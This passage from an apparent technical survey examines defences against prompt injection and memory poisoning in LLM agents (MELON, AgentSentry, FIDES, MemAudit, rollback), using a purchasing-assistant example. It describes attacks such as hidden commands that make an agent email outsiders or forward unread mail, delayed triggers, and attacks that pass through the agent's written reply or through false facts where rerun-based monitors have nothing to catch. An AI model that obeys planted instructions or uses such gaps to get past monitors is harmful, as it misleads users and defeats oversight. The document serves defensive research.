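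NeuroTaint was tested on 400 scenarios, in half of which untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. It found 187 of these 200 real cases and raised 16 false alarms. Exact or partial wording was the main evidence in only 60 of the real cases. NeuroTaint missed ten of the 85 that depended mainly on similarity of meaning, mostly after repeated paraphrasing.

The comparison system, FIDES, labels data and checks whether a path leads from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. It flagged 108 of the 200 real cases and 106 of the 200 harmless ones, so its warnings were almost useless as evidence that text had influenced an action. In four of the 20 agent frameworks it flagged nothing, possibly because of a problem with how the researchers connected it. In the other 16, it flagged about two-thirds of both the real and the harmless cases. But FIDES is designed to restrict risky flows as they happen,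 and a cautious restriction can be useful even when no attack is under way. Cai and colleagues also built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for.

### False facts from a trusted source

A source label can be correct even when the labeled text is false. If the buyer tells the assistant to rely on the certificates in suppliers' brochures, the buyer has permitted Supplier B's false claim to influence the recommendation. The claim is still correctly labeled "Supplier B's brochure", no instruction has entered the memory, and the assistant recommends the wrong pumps without breaking any rule.

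Fei and colleagues prove a version of this limit. When the user leaves a detail to be filled in from a document, labels that record only the channel are the same for a genuine document and a forged one, so their earlier bound for systems that read only text still applies. The software can do better only by authenticating the document's source, and even that wouldn't catch a genuine supplier who lies.

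Labels can still make such a claim easier to check. The draft could attribute the approval to Supplier B's brochure, so the buyer would know that nobody else had confirmed it. Software can sometimes also replace a suspect value if it has a more reliable record. In six attacked banking tasks, MemLineage could replace an attacker's account number with the one on a trusted bill. It completed five of the tasks this way, compared with four when it only refused the payment, and no attack succeeded with either method. For the pumps, the more reliable record would be the certifying body's register, which the assistant would have to consult before it wrote the recommendation.

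## Re-checking intermediate steps, replay and rollback

A checkpoint is a point between steps where software or a person can examine the intermediate result or save it before work continues. For example, a pipeline can look up a certificate at a checkpoint before drafting a recommendation. What a check compares the result with largely determines which attacks it can reveal.

| Compare the result with | In the purchasing assistant | Can reveal | Likely to miss |
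|---|---|---|---|
| The original request | Did the buyer ask for an email to this address? | Extra actions and lost restrictions | False facts about something the buyer did request |
| The source documents | Does the brochure give the price in the note? | Details the summariser changed or invented | Anything false in the brochure |
| A second derivation | Does another model get the same total from the same files? | Slips in the reasoning | False premises that both models read |
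| A rerun without the suspect input | Would the assistant still send this email without the brochure's text? | Actions that depend on planted text | Whether the text is true |

A rerun can expose a dormant instruction only after the trigger has arrived, and the software has to remove the planted text from wherever it is by then.

### MELON: rerunning a step without the user's request

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, keep the suspect text and remove the user's request instead. If the agent proposes the same action either way, the action probably comes from the text. The method, built for security, works like this:

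1. The agent proposes its next action as usual.
2. A second, masked run receives all the tool results so far, but with a neutral task such as summarising them in place of the user's request.
3. MELON stores every tool call that the masked run proposes. It keeps the earlier ones too, because the real run may finish the user's task before it turns to the attacker's.
4. MELON compares the real run's proposed calls with the stored ones and stops the agent if any are close enough in meaning.

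If a brochure contains a hidden command to email an outsider, the agent should propose that email in the masked run. If it also proposes the email in the real run, MELON stops the agent before the email is sent.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the cost of model calls. The share of attacked tasks that the agent completed safely fell from 69.1% to 58.8%, because MELON ends the whole run when it detects an attack. It also stopped 9 of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues regard these as real security risks, but users who keep such lists would still be unable to have the agent follow them.

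Of 66 examined attacks that got past MELON on three models, 48 (73%) achieved the attacker's goal through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so MELON had no tool call to compare. A biased pump recommendation is one such attack. MELON wouldn't be much more likely to catch the recommendation if the agent emailed it, because MELON compares only the recipients of emails.

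MELON may also miss conditional instructions, since the masked run would not normally act on an instruction whose condition is unmet. This may partly explain why attacks still succeeded at 92.6% of ClawTrojan's attacked steps with an adaptation of MELON in place.

### AgentSentry: rerunning a step with the commands removed

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, another security defence, add the opposite comparison, which keeps the user's request and removes the suspect commands. After each tool result, AgentSentry saves a snapshot and compares up to four versions of the next action, without carrying any of them out:

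| | Tool result as received | Tool result with commands removed |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Version A | Version B |
| Question about whether the text tries to control the agent | Version C | Version D |

In version C, the model quotes any controlling passages and states the action they call for. The software deletes those passages to make the cleaned text for B and D. For a proposed action a, the main score is

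L = p_A(a) − p_B(a)

where p_A and p_B are the shares of runs that propose a in versions A and B. The researchers used one run of each, so L = 1 means the action disappeared when the commands did. AgentSentry raises an alarm if L = 1 and the action from version C also disappears in D.

In one test, a user asked for a lunch appointment, and a calendar entry contained a hidden command to forward the user's unread email. The agent first proposed looking up a contact and creating the appointment, and it still proposed both actions after the cleaning. It then proposed reading the unread email. It did not propose that action in version B, so AgentSentry withheld it and continued from the cleaned text, and the user got the appointment.

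Continuing after an alarm preserves much more of the user's work than stopping. On 560 attacked office tasks, the agent completed 92.3% when it continued and 55.4% when it stopped at the alarm, and no attack succeeded in either case.

With AgentSentry, none of AgentDojo's 949 attacks succeeded on any of three models, compared with average success rates of 26–39% without a defence. AgentSentry intervened in 2 to 5 of 97 harmless tasks, depending on the model. However, AgentDojo's attacks mostly act soon after the agent reads them, and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the subset that Tan and colleagues ran, even without a defence.

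The researchers' 96 longer tasks are more relevant here because they included delayed triggers, poisoned memory and instructions spread over several sources. Eleven of the 96 attacks succeeded against AgentSentry (11.5%), and it intervened in 9 of 96 matching harmless tasks. Protection weakened as the gap between planting an attack and its effect grew, because AgentSentry has to find the original text to remove it.

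Two extra rules target delayed attacks. One recognises an action that planted text called for a few tool results earlier. The other looks for a shift in control from the user to the planted text over the last three tool results. Removing this second rule raised the number of successful attacks that collected too much private information from 7 to 43 out of 48. But the rule can also fire when a command first appears in the third tool result or later, even if the agent's action hasn't changed, so some of the benefit may come from removing anything that looks like a command.

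Zhang and colleagues also wrote attacks aimed at AgentSentry's methods. AgentSentry stopped 17 of the 19 that worked without it. The other two presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact. A rerun can show that an action depends on a command, but not whether an address is correct.

Running this protection on every task slows down harmless ones, which took 38.0 seconds on average instead of 17.1 and used 2.5 times as many tokens.

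### Checking a summary before the agent relies on it

Compaction is another good place for a checkpoint, since the agent may never read the full history afterwards. The methods below were built for reliability, and none has been tested against an attacker.

*Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent keep working from the full history while another process summarizes it. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps. A judge model then checks whether the summary contains the facts those steps used and supports the same plan. If it doesn't, the judge's diagnosis guides a repair of the summary before the agent switches to it.

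Slipstream raised the share of tasks solved by 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points. It also reduced total running time by 11–40%, because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. The judge took less than 1% of the running time. Writing summaries in parallel without a judge left accuracy close to its original level, so the accuracy gain came from the judge's check.

In the purchasing example, Slipstream could catch the lost approval rule if compaction happened just before drafting. The agent with the full history would plan to show the buyer a draft, while the summary's next step would be to email the manager. If the next three steps were only reading more brochures, the missing rule would not affect them, and the judge would probably accept the summary. A false certificate is even harder to catch, because an agent that has already accepted it may use it in the next steps, and the judge would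 then require the summary to keep it.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, compare each line of a summary with its sources. In 29 of the 35 failed runs they traced, the agent had acted on a particular line of the summary. Many of these lines were the summariser's own plans. Their method splits the summary into entries, retrieves related passages from the tool results, and has a small judge model estimate whether each entry came from those results or the previous summary. It then deletes entries that score below 0.5.

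The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points, and the judge cost $1.2–1.5 per 1,000 tasks. When the summarising model acted as its own judge, results were worse than without pruning in three of four settings.

This method could do harm if used as a security filter. A command in a brochure comes from a tool result, so the method treats it as sourced and keeps it. The user's instructions don't count as a source, because in these tests the single opening request remained visible after compaction. In a longer conversation, the software could delete the buyer's approval rule and keep the supplier's command. Min and Chen note that earlier user messages would have to count as sources in longer conversations, but they have not tested this.

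A step verifier scores each step of a task, not just the final result. Applied to the pump calculation, one could catch a mistake in adding €4,180 and €240, but it couldn't tell that a brochure gave the wrong seal price. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, built a verifier called TRACE that scores a summary by what the agent does next. It restores the same starting point, runs the agent for a few actions with the full history and with the summary, and counts the actions G that fail or repeat earlier work. The summary's cost is the difference between the averages:

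ΔG = E[G with summary] − E[G with full history]

The developers use these scores to choose better instructions for the summariser, so TRACE isn't a live check. It would also give a good score to a summary that led to a harmful email, if the email was sent on the first attempt.

### The last chance to stop an attack

A correct check can't prevent an attack if it comes too late. Tan and colleagues define the last intervention point as the step after which nobody can prevent the attack. When the harm is a misleading email, that point comes just before the email is sent. DASGuard blocks unauthorised external actions instead of cleaning them because it can't repair them afterwards.

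In the canary study, drift in the agent's wording gave no useful warning before this point. Wang also trained a classifier on 21 measurements of each run. It scored 0.853 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the training and test runs came from the same scenarios, and the classifier had partly learned to recognise which model was running. When Wang tested it on scenarios left out of training, the score fell to about chance (0.39–0.57).

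The most useful measurement was the average drift after the hostile text arrived. That average includes the harmful action, and a defender would need to know when the text arrived to calculate it. Drift may help an investigator afterwards, but this evidence doesn't support using it as an alarm.

Counting emails is a simpler check. Compromised GPT-4o-mini runs made 1.26 calls to the email tool on average, compared with 0.57 in clean runs. If a buyer asks for one email, the software can hold back a second. Counting wouldn't catch a false claim in the email the buyer requested.

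### Several checks with the same blind spot

Suppose three checks each catch 70% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.3³ = 0.027, or 2.7%. Now suppose that 10% of attacks are of a kind that none of the checks can detect, and that each check still catches 70% overall. Each must then miss 20 of the other 90 attacks in every 100, or 22.2% of them. With n checks, the share that gets through is

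0.10 + 0.90 × 0.222ⁿ

| Number of checks | Missed, independent errors | Missed, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 14.4% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 11.0% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Adding more checks of the same kind can't bring the last column below 10%. Similarly, in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline, three checks together caught only slightly more false figures than the first one alone.

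MELON's mathematical guarantee depends on the same assumption. Zhu and colleagues propose averaging many masked runs that use different neutral tasks. If n independent runs have an average similarity score μ on an attack, and the alarm threshold θ is lower than μ, then

P(miss) ≤ exp(−2n(μ − θ)²)

With μ = 0.7, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the limit is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. But an attack that works through the agent's written reply produces no harmful tool call, so all 100 comparisons have nothing to match, and the average stays below the threshold however many runs the defender adds.

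Two models that read the same false brochure are liable to make the same error, even if different companies made them. Checking the certifying body's register is more useful than asking a third model, because the supplier doesn't control the register.

### Restoring an earlier state

When somebody discovers an attack late, the planted text may already be in the conversation, a memory and several files. Rollback returns the system to a saved earlier state, but few systems support it. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it covered.

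A rollback has to undo file changes as well as delete the bad messages from the conversation. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a complete rollback also has to clean up the session history, recent memory writes and data cached by the model's server. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system built for reliability, therefore restores the agent's context and working environment together.

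The saved copies must be stored where the agent can't change them. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), only protected backups survived attacks that also destroyed the agent's own backups. The protected copies restored the files exactly in all eight attacks tested, but in the main recovery tests each successful restore also removed a legitimate update. Rolling the purchasing assistant back six weeks, to before the hostile brochure arrived, would also erase six weeks of good notes.

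Restoring a clean checkpoint can be quick once it has been identified, but finding the planted text among weeks of notes is usually harder. *ElephantAgent* (2026) describes ten recoveries after an injection, all of which returned to the latest checkpoint that did not contain the planted text. The recovery command took a median of 1.80 seconds.

### Finding the planted note

Replay can help with this search. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, start from a harmful output, remove one retrieved memory at a time and run the request again. If h measures how harmful an output is, the influence of memory m is

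influence(m) = h(original output) − h(output without m)

MemAudit combines this score with a second score for contradicting similar memories, then deletes the highest-ranked memories. On GPT-4o, the attack success rate fell from 70% to 0% for question answering and from 83.3% to 0% for an agent's tasks. Deleting the same number of memories at random left the rates at 74.0% and 87.3%. The highest success rate after an audit was 10%, for DeepSeek on question answering.

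Removing one memory at a time works less well when several support the same harmful output. If two notes say that Supplier B is certified, the assistant still recommends Supplier B when either one is removed, so each gets an influence score of zero. The contradiction score wouldn't help either, since the notes agree. The audit also can't start until somebody notices the bad recommendation.

Deleting a known planted memory is often enough to correct the next answer. When Gao and colleagues deleted the planted memory from the store and reran the request, more than 90% of the poisoned answers became clean. This doesn't show that other notes written under the planted memory's influence are safe.

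### Removing what came from it

Suppose the assistant used the false certificate to write a second note, "Use Supplier B for drinking-water jobs". Deleting the first note leaves the second in place. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, repair such chains in five steps:

1. During normal work, the software records which notes and tool results each step used.
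2. Once somebody has identified a false note, the software follows these links to everything that may depend on it.
3. It keeps any dependent item that also has support from elsewhere.
4. It deletes the false note and puts unsupported notes in quarantine, where an auditor can read them but the agent can't retrieve them.
5. It reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer.

In 150 test cases, this method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% when a language model decided what to repair. It kept every sound memory and used 41.8% fewer model calls. However, when the agent reused the repaired memory, the original failure came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the other method.

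Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to rerunning fewer steps. Two of their rules may contribute. The first preserves an item if one independent source supports any part of it, so an old invoice that confirms Supplier B's price could preserve a note that also mentions the certificate. The second quarantines a derived note only if it repeats a specific detail from the false one, such as a number, date or status, so "Use Supplier B for drinking-water jobs" might stay active.

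Source labels allow a broader cleanup. In tests with 30 planted memories, *memorywire* (2026) found that deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best of seven procedures. That procedure scored 0.64 on a scale where both doing nothing and wiping the whole memory score zero. For the purchasing assistant, this deletion would remove most of what it knows about suppliers. When a command was embedded in a useful memory from a trusted source, no automatic procedure could remove it without losing the rest of the memory, so the system sets such memories aside for a person to review. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) proposes gradually weakening suspicious memories instead of deleting them.

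A retry needs a context free of tainted material. *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) rebuilds the context only from approved items, such as the original request and verified claims. This is safer than leaving a bad note in the context and telling the agent to ignore it. The search for notes derived from the bad one may still be incomplete, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends stating which derived notes the operator has repaired and tested.

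### Why rollback can't recall an email

Restoring the assistant's files doesn't remove an email from the purchasing manager's inbox, and it can cause a second email. *ACRFence* (2026) describes an agent that transfers money and then returns to a checkpoint from before the transfer. On the retry, the model generates a new reference number, so the bank accepts the payment as a new transaction. To prevent this, the software needs a log of outside actions that the rollback doesn't erase, so that it can reuse the recorded result instead of paying again.

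Some actions can be partly remedied by a compensating action, such as cancelling an order. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which actions the system can reverse and requiring explicit permission for the rest. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a compensating action helps only if one exists and succeeds. The assistant can send the manager a correction, but the manager may already have ordered the pumps.

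### Where to check the purchasing assistant

The most important checkpoint is just before the email goes out. The application should hold the message and compare its recipient and purpose with the buyer's original words, not a summary. If the buyer asked to approve the draft, it should show the recommendation with the claims it was based on and their sources. Human review is most useful here because everything before this point can still be undone.

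The write step is the next priority because a false note can affect every later question about pumps, and the full brochure is still available for comparison. The software should check that the note matches the brochure, attribute the certificate claim to Supplier B, and record which later notes use the note. It should also save the previous version of the memory where the agent can't alter it.

During drafting, rerunning the step without a particular claim can show whether the recommendation depends on it. Removing only the certificate claim is more informative than removing Supplier B's whole brochure, since no assistant could recommend a supplier it knew nothing about. If the recommendation then changes to Supplier A, the decision depends on the certificate claim, and the assistant should look it up in the certifying body's register.

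Running every check at every step would multiply the work and the false alarms. Simple screening is enough for most brochures when they arrive, and the firm can save reruns and outside lookups for recommendations that could lead to a purchase. If the register has no entry for Supplier B, the assistant has to correct its stored notes as well as the draft, or the false certificate will reappear the next time somebody asks about pumps.
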